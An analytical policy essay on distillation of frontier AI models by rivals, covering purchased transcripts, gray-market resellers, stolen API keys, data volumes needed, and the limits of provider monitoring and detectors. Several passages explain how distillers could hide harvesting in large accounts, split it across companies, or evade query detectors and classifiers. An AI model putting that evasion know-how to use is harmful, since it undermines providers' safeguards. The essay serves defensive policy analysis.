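The evidence of actual distillation is much stronger for applications and routing services. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained on transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which it had bought from data vendors. Those people had reached Claude through intermediaries, such as third-party applications and routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them. SenseTime didn't need its own account to get the transcripts, though it did use Claude for other parts of the project, including writing the distillation pipeline and monitoring training runs.

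A transcript passed from a user to an intermediary and then to a vendor before SenseTime bought it. A provider that checked the intermediary's documents would have learned nothing about SenseTime. It might not have learned much about the user either, since the requests came from the intermediary's account.

In describing the case, Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts SenseTime bought, or whether the intermediaries were approved businesses or gray-market resellers using false accounts. If they were resellers, the case shows that a market for logged conversations exists, but not that vetted customers supply it.

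The prices in that market could be tempting. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that records of what users do inside AI applications sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, and complete records of a work task for about 10,000. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would bring in 10 to 30 million yuan, or roughly $1.4 million to $4.3 million at 7 yuan to the dollar. The article describes a founder with a profitable application who asked a friend at DeepSeek where the technology was heading. The friend suggested giving up the product and selling data, and the prices tempted the founder.

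This is one anonymous anecdote, and the application may not have run on an American model. But it illustrates the risk better than any of the fraud cases, because the founder had a real product and real users, and before that conversation would have passed an identity check without deceiving anyone.

*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that proxy operators who resell American models in China also harvest their users' requests and sell the logs as training data. According to Anthropic, this often happens without the users' knowledge or consent.

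The market is busy and barely hidden. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 businesses sell access to Claude (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms has completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another reseller, CloseAI, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients and budgets for banned accounts as an ordinary operating cost. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) considers such sales illegal and argues that the US government already has the tools to go after the sellers.

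Most of this trade bypasses vetting. It could still involve a vetted customer if an employee sold spare quota to a reseller, or if a contractor used a cheap proxy for the customer's work and the proxy's operator kept a copy.

Legitimate routing services raise a milder form of the problem. A service such as OpenRouter lets a developer reach many companies' models through one connection. It can send requests under its own credentials, so the model's provider sees the router, not the developer. OpenRouter offers a setting that restricts requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but CNAS points out that users have to turn it on themselves. Someone who intends to distill a model without permission will leave it off. CNAS regards these services as unintentional helpers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also list third-party aggregators and cloud platforms among the routes that Chinese companies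 have used.

Anthropic found that MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose its owner. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes from this that MiniMax set up the service to harvest users' conversations for training.

That conclusion is plausible but not certain. Claude is hard to buy in China, so a reseller might offer only American models because those are the ones customers will pay extra for. Leaving out the parent company's own models is harder to explain commercially, unless the point was to hide the connection. Anthropic has stronger evidence about who owned the service than about why it existed. It also doesn't say that the shell company ever passed an identity check, so the company may have deceived its users more than any provider.

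### Stolen access to a real customer's account

Anthropic says that proxy services often run on keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals, and that distillation campaigns commonly use such keys. It does not say what share of any campaign's traffic used stolen keys, or how carefully it had vetted the companies they were stolen from.

Thefts for other purposes are better documented. In September Anthropic described a group of criminals who stole AI keys during several break-ins. It suspects that they belong to the ShinyHunters extortion collective. One of them used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. A distiller with the same key could have spent those three weeks collecting outputs.

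The thieves had taken the keys from the victims' software vendors. A company that guards its own systems well can therefore still lose a key it has given to a vendor. One theft can also expose many companies. Another member of the group broke into a software vendor and stole more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens from over 40 corporate tenants. Those were not keys to AI models, but a vendor that stored its clients' AI keys could lose them in the same way.

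Microsoft's case against a network it calls Storm-2139 shows how thieves can turn stolen access into a business. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court. Two months later it amended the complaint to name four of them, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how some members built the tools and others sold access to AI services through customers' stolen credentials. The buyers used that access to make sexual images of celebrities and other forbidden content. CyberScoop reported that the scheme produced thousands of images.

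The network didn't depend on a single provider. One defendant also had what appeared to be stolen Google keys, according to Microsoft's complaint. According to an anonymous tip that Microsoft published, one proxy had more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that number, and the complaint's claims are allegations in a civil suit.

Storm-2139 sold access to AI models to buyers who wanted pictures, so it was not a distillation campaign. But a laboratory could have bought that access as easily as anyone else. CNAS places the network in the same resale market that serves Chinese developers.

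### Weak vetting or a limit of vetting

The strongest reply to this argument is that most of the known cases involve weak vetting, so they are little evidence of what good vetting could do. Anthropic's February disclosure supports this reply, since Anthropic then tightened its checks on the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. So do the cases above, none of which clearly involves both distillation and a vetted customer.

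| Case | Did anyone train on the outputs? | Did they come through a vetted customer? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's use of Claude | Anthropic did not allege it | OpenAI was openly identified |
| xAI's use of OpenAI's models | "Partly", by Musk's admission | Unknown |
| Data vendors | Possible, but without proof | Unknown |
| SenseTime's purchased transcripts | Yes, according to Anthropic | Unknown |
| MiniMax's shell company | Probably, by Anthropic's inference | No sign of it |
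| Access to Mythos Preview | No sign of it | No, through Anthropic's own contractor |
| Storm-2139 | No sign of it | Through real customers' stolen keys |

The missing combination weakens the case against vetting. It would count for more if providers reliably detected and disclosed distillation of their models, and there is reason to doubt that they do. The NSA, CISA and FBI reported in September that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic's report from the same month describes only one distillation case involving Fable, Zhipu's abandoned attempt. Anthropic may have missed Moonshot's campaign, or known of it and left it out, or the agencies may be mistaken. In either of the first two cases, Anthropic's report does not include a large campaign against its best generally available model.

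Vetting works well against known AI developers, because a provider can recognize the name xAI on an application and refuse it, or allow only benchmarking. It works much less well against a data vendor, or a software company that starts training its own model. Every document these customers submit could be true, so a stricter identity check would only confirm the same facts. The argument against vetting is sound in principle for these customers, but nobody has published a well-documented case of one turning outputs into training data.

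The reply is mostly right about resellers and shell companies. These businesses depend on false accounts or hidden owners, and a thorough investigation of ownership might have exposed MiniMax's connection to its proxy service. Restricted programs can also exclude most intermediaries, as Anthropic does by limiting use to internal work.

A provider can vet an application correctly, and the owner can still decide to sell its logs later, after seeing what the data is worth. SenseTime's purchases show that laboratories will buy such logs, and the prices in China suggest that they will pay well. If vetted customers are leaking training data on a large scale today, it is most likely happening through third-party applications built on generally available models.

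Contractors fall somewhere in between. A provider could make misuse easier to trace by asking for the name of every person with a login. But the Mythos leak apparently began with somebody who already had legitimate access and would have passed a passport check.

Account theft is the clearest case where better identity checks don't help, because the victim is honest and the provider has already identified it correctly. A provider can require stronger account security, such as OpenAI's hardware-backed passkeys, but this protects the account without telling the provider more about the customer. Anthropic says distillers already use stolen accounts. How much data they can collect before someone notices depends on the victim's quota and on whether their queries stand out from its normal traffic.

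## How much output a rival needs, and whether it would stand out in a large account

Supporters and critics of identity vetting disagree first about how much output a rival needs to distill a useful model. If it is more than an ordinary business could ever use, a provider can spot the rival from its volume alone, but any large account could hide a small amount. The published figures support both views because they describe different goals. A few hundred examples can teach a small model one task, while Alibaba's campaign against Claude may have involved trillions of tokens.

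### Estimates from real datasets and campaigns

The best-documented dataset is the one behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek fine-tuned an earlier base model, V3, on about 800,000 examples. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, assumed an average of 8,000 tokens per example, which gives 6.4 billion tokens. In the later *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), it assumed 5,000, which gives 4 billion. The lower figure is probably closer, because about 200,000 of the examples came from V3's own fine-tuning and were probably much shorter than the reasoning examples.

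DeepSeek generated this data largely with its own models, so the 6.4 billion tokens are a rough guide to how much output a rival might need, not a count of harvested output. They equal about 0.04% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek first trained V3. Epoch AI concluded that a limited amount of fine-tuning on reasoning traces can turn a base model into a competent reasoner, but only if the base model is already good.

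The usual estimate for actual campaigns comes from *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert took the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each, and got 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought ten times as many would be reasonable. CNAS applied the same method to the campaign of 100,000 prompts that Google reported and got 1 to 2.5 billion tokens. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion.

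All of these campaign estimates depend on Lambert's assumption about the length of each exchange, because Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not the number of tokens. The assumption may be too high for output. An agent works in many small steps, and each request usually repeats the history so far, so most of the tokens in an exchange can be input. If the average reply had only 1,000 tokens, the February campaigns would have yielded about 16 billion tokens of output, less than Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

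Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation delivered "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns harvested. This is weak evidence that a modest dataset is enough, because Anthropic gave no scores or dataset sizes. The campaigns in the same report range from about 400,000 to 151 million exchanges, so "fewer" could mean 100,000 or 100 million.

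### Experiments on small datasets

Published experiments are more specific, though most use small models. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on reasoning traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Before this training, the model scored 0.76% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems. Training on only questions and final answers raised the score to 3.43%, while training on traces raised it to 51.75–54.78%, depending on which model produced them.

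The gain was much smaller on MATH, a set of competition problems. The student scored 11.25% after training on answers alone, compared with 12.09% using traces from Gemini, 16.33% using Claude's and 14.83% using GPT's. Part of the jump on GSM8K may come from learning how to format an answer, since a score below 1% on such easy problems suggests that the untrained model rarely answered in the right format.

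GSM8K's standard training set has about 7,500 problems. Three worked answers to each, at 500 tokens per answer, would total about 11 million tokens. A team of programmers with coding agents could use that many in a day.

A single narrow task can take even less output. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), researchers had models write structured summaries of 401 articles, then trained student models of under 1 billion parameters on them. Students of a reasoning teacher averaged 76.2 on three quality checks, against 57.0 for students of an equally large teacher without reasoning. Almost all of the difference came from how specific the stated takeaways were. This shows that a few hundred examples can pass on a teacher's particular strength, but both teachers were small open models, so the experiment didn't test what a frontier model would add.

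The R1 dataset provides a test on larger student models. DeepSeek used it to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model, and Epoch AI compared the published results on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
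| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Training on 4 to 6.4 billion tokens brought the largest student within about ten points of its teacher on all three tests. The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half on the other two. DeepSeek described ordinary fine-tuning on saved examples, which a customer could also do, but Epoch AI says in a footnote that the students also learned from the teacher's probabilities.

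Epoch AI tried to convert such results into computing power saved. Distillation appeared to give a several-fold saving over ordinary initial training on GPQA, and a hundredfold or more on MATH. Epoch AI was suspicious of both estimates because they differed so much, so it looked for broader evidence and found two rough indications. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, using a process that included distillation among other things. OpenAI's mini models perform only slightly worse on many tests than the models they were distilled from, though they are probably several times smaller. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation gives a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities, and a larger one for a developer that wants only one narrow skill.

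Theory supports the same conclusion for a customer, because somebody else has already trained the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, gives a formula that predicts a student's performance from the computing budget and how it is divided between teacher and student. When a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training until the budget becomes large for the student's size. However, the students in the study learned from the teacher's probabilities, so a customer who sees only text might gain less.

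### A worked example

Suppose a verified company produces 1 billion output tokens a day, perhaps because 10,000 engineers each use 100,000. Let $D$ be the size of the dataset that a distiller wants, $V$ the account's daily output, $T$ the number of days and $n$ the number of similar accounts sharing the work. The share of each account's output that goes to distillation is

$$s = \frac{D}{nVT}.$$

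To collect 6.4 billion tokens from this one account in 90 days, the distiller needs about 71 million a day, or 7% of the company's output. Over a year, it needs 17.5 million a day, which is under 2%. A holiday or a product launch could easily change a software company's use by more than that, so the total volume would not reveal the distiller, though the content of the requests might.

The 150 to 400 billion tokens Lambert estimates would take up the company's entire output for 150 to 400 days, leaving none for its business.

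Spreading the collection over a year makes the traffic harder to notice, but the data loses value in the meantime. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long models that anyone can download take to match earlier scores of the best proprietary models. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. With a lag like that, much of the data collected over a year would have come from a model no better on those benchmarks than one the rival could download for free by the end of the year. A rival that wants to stay close to the frontier probably has to collect its data within a few months.

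These figures also assume that every token is usable. Developers usually generate more answers than they need and discard the bad ones. If the distiller keeps one answer in four, it must generate 25.6 billion tokens, or 28% of the company's output over 90 days, which is much harder to pass off as ordinary growth.

But the company might not need to send any extra requests. It could save the answers that its engineers receive in their normal work, as the software company in the first section did. If one token in twenty were worth keeping, it would have 6.4 billion useful tokens after 128 days, and its traffic would not change. This data would cover only the tasks that the company does, and a model would learn less from it without the hidden reasoning traces. A rival that wants a better coding model might still find a year of real programming tasks attractive.

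The cost would not deter a serious developer. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, 6.4 billion tokens would cost $160,000, and 150 to 400 billion would cost $3.75 million to $10 million. At $60 per million, which OpenAI charged for its o1 model in January 2025, the same amounts would cost $384,000 and $9 million to $24 million. Input tokens would add to the cost, and for agent work they could cost more than the output. For comparison, Epoch AI put the computing cost of turning V3 into R1 at around $1 million.

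The account's size matters more than the price. Providers don't routinely publish how much their largest customers use, so the table below covers accounts whose output differs by up to a hundredfold. It shows the share of an account's 90-day output that each dataset would take, using Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the campaigns.

| Dataset | Tokens | 100 million a day | 1 billion a day | 10 billion a day |
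|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign reported by Google | 1–2.5 billion | 11–28% | 1–3% | 0.1–0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set | 6.4 billion | 71% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 20 billion | 2.2 times the total | 22% | 2% |
| Anthropic's February campaigns | 150–400 billion | 17–44 times | 1.7–4.4 times | 17–44% |
| Alibaba's campaign | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 170–420 times | 17–42 times | 1.7–4.2 times |

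A large account produces enough output to cover a narrow dataset, but not a campaign like Alibaba's. The campaign would be too big even if Lambert's assumed reply length is far too high. At only 1,000 tokens per reply, Alibaba's exchanges would total 151 billion tokens, still more than the example company produces in 90 days. The February campaigns are less clear, because at that length they would take only about 18% of the company's output.

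Anthropic's September report contains one figure for the traffic of a real application. A network of fraudulent dating apps, whose instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion service, sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. DeepSeek's campaign made five times as many exchanges in the same length of time. Xiaomi's made about 20,000 exchanges a day, an eighth of the dating apps' daily traffic. Xiaomi's campaign could therefore have been hidden in the request volume of a single popular application, but DeepSeek's was too large.

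### Longer transcripts, grading and pooled data

Agents are making each training example longer. CNAS contrasts problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve with problems that take 10 million. A thousand of the longer solutions would contain 10 billion tokens, more than the R1 dataset. A distiller who wants long agent transcripts therefore needs more tokens from fewer tasks, and a thousand long sessions would barely stand out to a provider that counts requests. Honest customers' agents also use more tokens, so the ordinary traffic in which a distiller could hide is growing.

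Using the teacher as a grader reduces the output a rival needs, because a grade may be only a few words long. A hundred thousand grades of 50 tokens each come to 5 million output tokens, or 0.5% of one day's output for the example company. The teacher might have to read 400 million tokens of answers to assign them, so a provider would need to watch input as well as output to notice the grading.

Grading a whole training run, though, could take hundreds of millions of requests. Epoch AI estimated that R1's main phase of reinforcement learning had about 8,000 steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 attempts at every question, or about 524 million attempts in total. A customer that had Claude grade all of them over 90 days would send about 5.8 million requests a day, roughly twice Alibaba's peak. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have covered just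 over two of the 8,000 steps, even if all of them had been grades. A distiller is more likely to buy a modest number of grades and train its own grading model on them.

The easiest way to make a large harvest look small is to split it among several companies. If ten companies like the one in the example shared the work for a year, the 150 to 400 billion tokens would make up between 4% and 11% of each one's output. Alibaba's harvest would still make up at least 41%, so a distiller would need around 50 such companies to bring even the low estimate below 10%. Recruiting 50 real businesses is much harder than opening 5,000 false accounts, and any of the businesses could be caught or report the scheme.

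However, the companies do not need to know about each other. A data vendor like the one that supplied SenseTime can pool logs from many applications without changing the volume of any single account.

### How much distillation helps rivals

A dataset small enough not to stand out in a large account is a serious problem only if it helps the rival. Anthropic said in February that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Lambert, who builds open models and routinely uses distillation, thinks this is exaggerated.

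Lambert's main argument on Interconnects is that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, and most of the computation for it goes into generating the student's own attempts, which text bought from Claude cannot replace. Distillation gives the student a better starting point, but the student still needs reinforcement learning. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, from the summer of 2026, argues that the contribution of fine-tuning data has shrunk as developers have spent more on reinforcement learning.

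The strongest model may also be a poor teacher. Lambert reports that the developers of leading open datasets struggled to update their methods to use the strongest models, and that a smaller, unexpected model was often a better teacher. Researchers have seen student models get worse after training on some teachers' outputs. If strong models are commonly poor teachers, a rival with Mythos transcripts could gain less than the model's abilities suggest, and keeping the strongest models from rivals would protect less than it seems to.

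Other sceptics agree about the overall effect. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) calls it "oversold". It accepts that frontier outputs give a student model an efficient start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

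After American officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3, outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Lambert thought Claude Fable 5 had probably come out too late for training on its outputs to affect K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI later reported that Moonshot had taken data from Fable 5 to train K3. Both claims could be right if the data made little difference to the finished model. The agencies did not publish a measurement of the data's effect.

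On the other side, CNAS argues that these skilled, well-funded firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake by distilling on this scale if it weren't worth the cost. That is a good reason to think the benefit exceeds the cost, but the cost may be low. Resellers offer discounts and some accounts run on stolen cards, so a laboratory could find the data worth buying even if it improved the model only slightly. Lambert adds that Chinese laboratories are short of chips, and buying answers is partly a way to rent someone else's chips.

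CNAS also cites a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese companies to stop relying on "shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output in training. These sources establish that many developers train on this output and consider it useful, but not how much worse their models would be without it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) describe the influence as "plausibly significant" and list it beside smuggled chips, espionage and purchased training environments, any of which could account for some of the same progress.

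Measuring distillation's effect directly would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders lack the developer's base model, its private training data and the harvested outputs, and that the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmarks cannot replace this experiment. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles. That pattern fits distillation, since coding and science skills may be easier to extract, but it fits equally well with developers putting their limited resources into the skills customers pay for.

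The timing of Chinese progress doesn't settle the matter either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American policy group SCSP, measures the American lead with an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. American agencies say the distillation campaigns had begun by late 2024, so they were already under way when the lead grew. It might have grown more without them. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation".

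Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a gap like this several times smaller but doesn't close it. It also notes that developers could limit the effect by offering their best models only to selected customers.

Lambert concedes that distillation is most useful when a model enters a new domain where American laboratories are far ahead, because a first set of good solutions gives reinforcement learning something to build on. This is the most important point for vetted customers, because developers restrict models that have this kind of lead, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws. Twenty thousand security transcripts of 50,000 tokens each would contain 1 billion tokens, about 1% of the example company's output over 90 days. A distiller might not have to ask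 about security at all. Anthropic found that general reasoning ability carries over, so a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either.

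## What a provider can see of a vetted customer's use

A distiller may need so little of a large account's output that the account's total volume doesn't reveal the distillation, as with the software company that could collect a useful dataset from 7% of its traffic. To catch this, the provider would have to notice something other than volume. Supporters of monitoring want providers to improve that kind of detection and rely less on admission, since even a vetted customer has to send every request to the provider's servers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American AI companies to take three immediate actions. The first was better detection, and none was an identity check.

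Anthropic's monitoring caught MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training on Claude's outputs. Anthropic identified MiniMax from the metadata of its requests and the infrastructure behind them, then compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans. But some of the evidence probably came from MiniMax's attempts to hide its identity, and a vetted customer that uses its own name, payment details and network would not leave that kind of evidence.

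### Which signals still work

CNAS sorts the signs of distillation into four kinds:

- Identity signals concern who is making the request. They include the account's age, email address and payment method, and whether the person using a key is its real owner.
- Network signals concern where the request comes from, and whether that fits the location on the account.
- Behavioral signals include the volume of requests, templates that recur across many accounts, and sudden moves to newly released models.
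- Prompt signals are what the requests ask for and what the model returns.

Identity and network signals would not reveal a company that distills under its own name. They can still help a provider notice when someone else is using the company's account. For example, an API key used from an unfamiliar network may be stolen. But these signals would miss a contractor who copies outputs while logged in at the customer's office.

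Behavioral signals can also have innocent explanations. MiniMax switched quickly to a new Claude model, but a software company might do the same because its engineers want the better model. Repeated templates are normal too, because an application built on Claude puts the same instructions in front of every request. A provider can instead compare a customer's current use with its past use. This might reveal a thief using the customer's account or a new project, but not a customer that has been distilling since its first day.

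CNAS points out that resellers can disguise almost everything about a request except the prompt, because the model has to read it to answer. Vetted customers can't hide their prompts from the model either, so a provider can always examine those prompts if it is allowed to.

### The agencies' monitoring advice

The agencies recommend that companies look for unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behavior. They also name three patterns of use to monitor, all of which are most useful for detecting accounts presented as smaller than they are.

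One signal a provider can see is the ratio of usage to subscriptions. A team of developers sharing one premium subscription will use it more than a single person could, so this ratio should catch the bulk buying that the agencies describe. It would also catch a vetted customer's employee who shares a login with outsiders. A provider can learn little from it about a company that pays for each token.

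Another sign is a new account that immediately uses its full quota. This is suspicious if someone opened the account an hour ago with a disposable email address, but a company that joins a restricted program to search its whole codebase for security flaws has good reason to do the same on its first day.

The agencies also advise watching for "enterprise-scale throughput patterns". Request volume typical of a large company is a good reason to investigate an account that supposedly belongs to one person, but it is normal for a vetted enterprise.

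The rest of the advice is to alter responses to suspected distillers and to compare activity across developers, cloud platforms and routing services. Comparing activity could help when a customer splits its collection among several providers so that each sees only a fragment. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, which are short codes computed from suspicious prompts. This would let companies find matches without showing each other the text. Technology companies already share hashes of terrorist content.

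Matching hashes would be good evidence against a network that sends the same templates to every provider, but weaker evidence against a vetted customer. Anyone choosing between Claude and GPT will send both the same questions, so honest evaluators would also produce matches, and a distiller that gave each provider different tasks would produce none. CNAS also says companies are unsure what they may share under antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of customers' content and records. CNAS wants the government to issue guidance.

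### The same prompts for different purposes

If a provider reads the prompts, it will find that most requests a distiller would send also have an innocent use.

| Request | Permitted use | Use in distilling a rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Solve 10,000 programming problems | Comparing models before buying one | Examples for fine-tuning |
| Write 10,000 realistic customer complaints | Testing a support system without using real customers' data | Practice tasks for the student |
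| Score 10,000 answers from another model | Checking the quality of the company's own chatbot | Rewards for reinforcement learning |
| Sort 10,000 documents and explain each choice | Training a small sorting model with the provider's approval | Training data for a general model |

The case in the last row is fairly common. Developers sometimes authorize distillation to adapt a model to a specialized field such as life sciences, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* says that distillation is standard in the industry and that using commercial models for it has long been a gray area. The Allen Institute used a mix of open and closed models to train its Olmo models. A prompt that openly asks for training data is therefore weak evidence that the customer is breaking its contract.

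*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) supports this with an experiment. Khilar built a detector for coordinated distillation and tested it on harmless groups of 3 or 10 accounts that were running a standard math benchmark. It raised an alarm in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as for real distillation. It also caught questions written by people slightly more often than machine-made ones, although Khilar had expected it to recognize machine-made training data. The detector was reacting to several accounts changing topic together, which also happens whenever several employees of a company start testing a model.

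Requests for hidden reasoning are less ambiguous, because few ordinary customers need a model's full reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes new defenses, including a classifier that blocks attempts to extract these traces, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began. However, a customer that saves only the visible answers does not need to send the requests this classifier blocks.

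Anthropic ran into the same limit with the toxin research, where it found that "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user". That finding is only an analogy for distillation, which is in one way harder to block. Some biological requests are dangerous whoever sends them, so a classifier can block those topics for everyone. But a distiller may want only good answers to ordinary programming questions, which the provider can hardly refuse.

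### Tests of detectors

Judging many requests together should work better than judging them one by one. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) represented each query's meaning as a list of numbers. They measured how much a batch of new queries differed from a batch of past innocent ones by comparing the similarity of queries within each batch with the similarity between the batches. To set the alarm threshold, they used only the differences between innocent batches. They tested the method on 14 pairings of attack and normal queries and called it a strong baseline.

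Khilar gave the same method a harder test on real chatbot conversations. In each of 24 weeks, Khilar planted 50 distilling accounts among the real users, each sending no more queries than a typical user. The method should have raised false alarms in 1% of weeks but raised them in 11.6%, because ordinary traffic drifts over time. It detected a campaign of math problems in 60% of weeks, a coding campaign in 32%, and a campaign covering a broad mix of tasks in only 1%.

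Khilar's best detectors look for groups of accounts whose topics shift together. On 17 later weeks not used in the design, they caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Evading detection also made campaigns less useful to the distiller. When Khilar trained a small student model on each campaign's data, the campaigns that escaped every detector improved it at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did.

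These results are encouraging for a provider that faces thousands of false accounts, but Khilar calls query monitoring "a filter, not a wall". The planted accounts made up at least 14% of those monitored. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught many of them while keeping false alarms rare, and their share on a real service would usually be far lower. The data also came from consumer chats, not business software.

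These results are less encouraging for vetted customers. Khilar's detectors identify coordination among supposedly unrelated accounts, but engineers at the same company normally coordinate. A company that distills alone is closer to a single suspicious account, and monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught almost nothing in Khilar's tests. But a large customer sends far more requests than those accounts did, which gives the provider more to analyze.

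The provider of a restricted program also has the advantage of knowing which accounts to watch. Khilar calculates how much a distiller could then hide from the best possible test. Let $p$ be the share of ordinary queries that would be useful for distillation, $n$ the number of queries the distiller sends, and $\alpha$ the false alarm rate that the provider accepts. An ordinary user would send about $pn$ useful queries anyway, and the distiller can add only about

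$$\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

more before the test is likely to notice. In the chatbot data, $p$ was 1.48%. A distiller sending 1,640 queries a week for 12 weeks could hide about 51 extra queries, which is very few.

But this limits only the queries that a distiller adds to normal use, and a software company that only saves the answers its engineers receive adds none. Khilar also shows that if honest users produce the same traffic as the distiller in a share $\pi$ of weeks, a test with false alarm rate $\alpha$ can catch the distiller at most $\alpha/\pi$ of the time. Honest software companies produce such traffic every week, so $\pi$ is 1, and the test would flag the distiller no more often than it flags an honest customer. Better software cannot fix this, because the distiller's requests are the same as an honest customer's.

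### How many flags would be right

Suppose that a provider did have a good detector. Most customers are honest, so even a low rate of false positives can produce as many wrong flags as right ones. If $k$ of $N$ customers distill, and the detector flags a share $t$ of the distillers and a share $f$ of the honest customers, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{tk}{tk + f(N-k)}.$$

If 10 of 10,000 customers are distilling, a detector that catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest customers would flag 9 distillers and about 10 honest customers, so about 47% of its flags would be right. In a program of 200 customers with one distiller, about 82% would be right. The share is higher because one in 200 customers is a distiller instead of one in 1,000, not because the program is smaller. The table adds higher false positive rates, with $t$ still at 90%.

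| Honest customers wrongly flagged | 10,000 customers, 10 distilling | 200 customers, 1 distilling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47% of 19 flags are right | 82% of about 1 flag |
| 1% | 8% of 109 flags | 31% of about 3 flags |
| 5% | 2% of 509 flags | 8% of about 11 flags |

A detector whose flags are right about half the time is good enough for deciding which customers to call, and a company with 10,000 business customers can manage nineteen calls. The detector would be a poor basis for automatic bans, because about ten honest companies would lose a service they may depend on. At a false positive rate of 5%, even the calls would take a lot of staff time, and nearly all of them would go to innocent customers.

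Repeating the test makes the problem worse. If the provider runs it every month and the errors are independent, by the end of a year it will have wrongly flagged about 119 of the 10,000 customers at least once, compared with at most 10 distillers. In practice, the same honest customers would probably trigger the alarm repeatedly, and the provider could clear them after the first conversation. A distiller working at a cleared customer would then be harder to catch, because the provider might dismiss later alarms.

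According to 许, Anthropic's classifier has a false positive rate below 0.1%. That rate seems to be a share of legitimate requests, whereas the similar figure in the first row refers to customers. The classifier blocks individual requests, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests only when the safeguard that blocked them has a false positive rate below 0.1%, which makes sense if the rate is measured per request. The classifier also covers only attempts to extract reasoning traces, not distillation in general.

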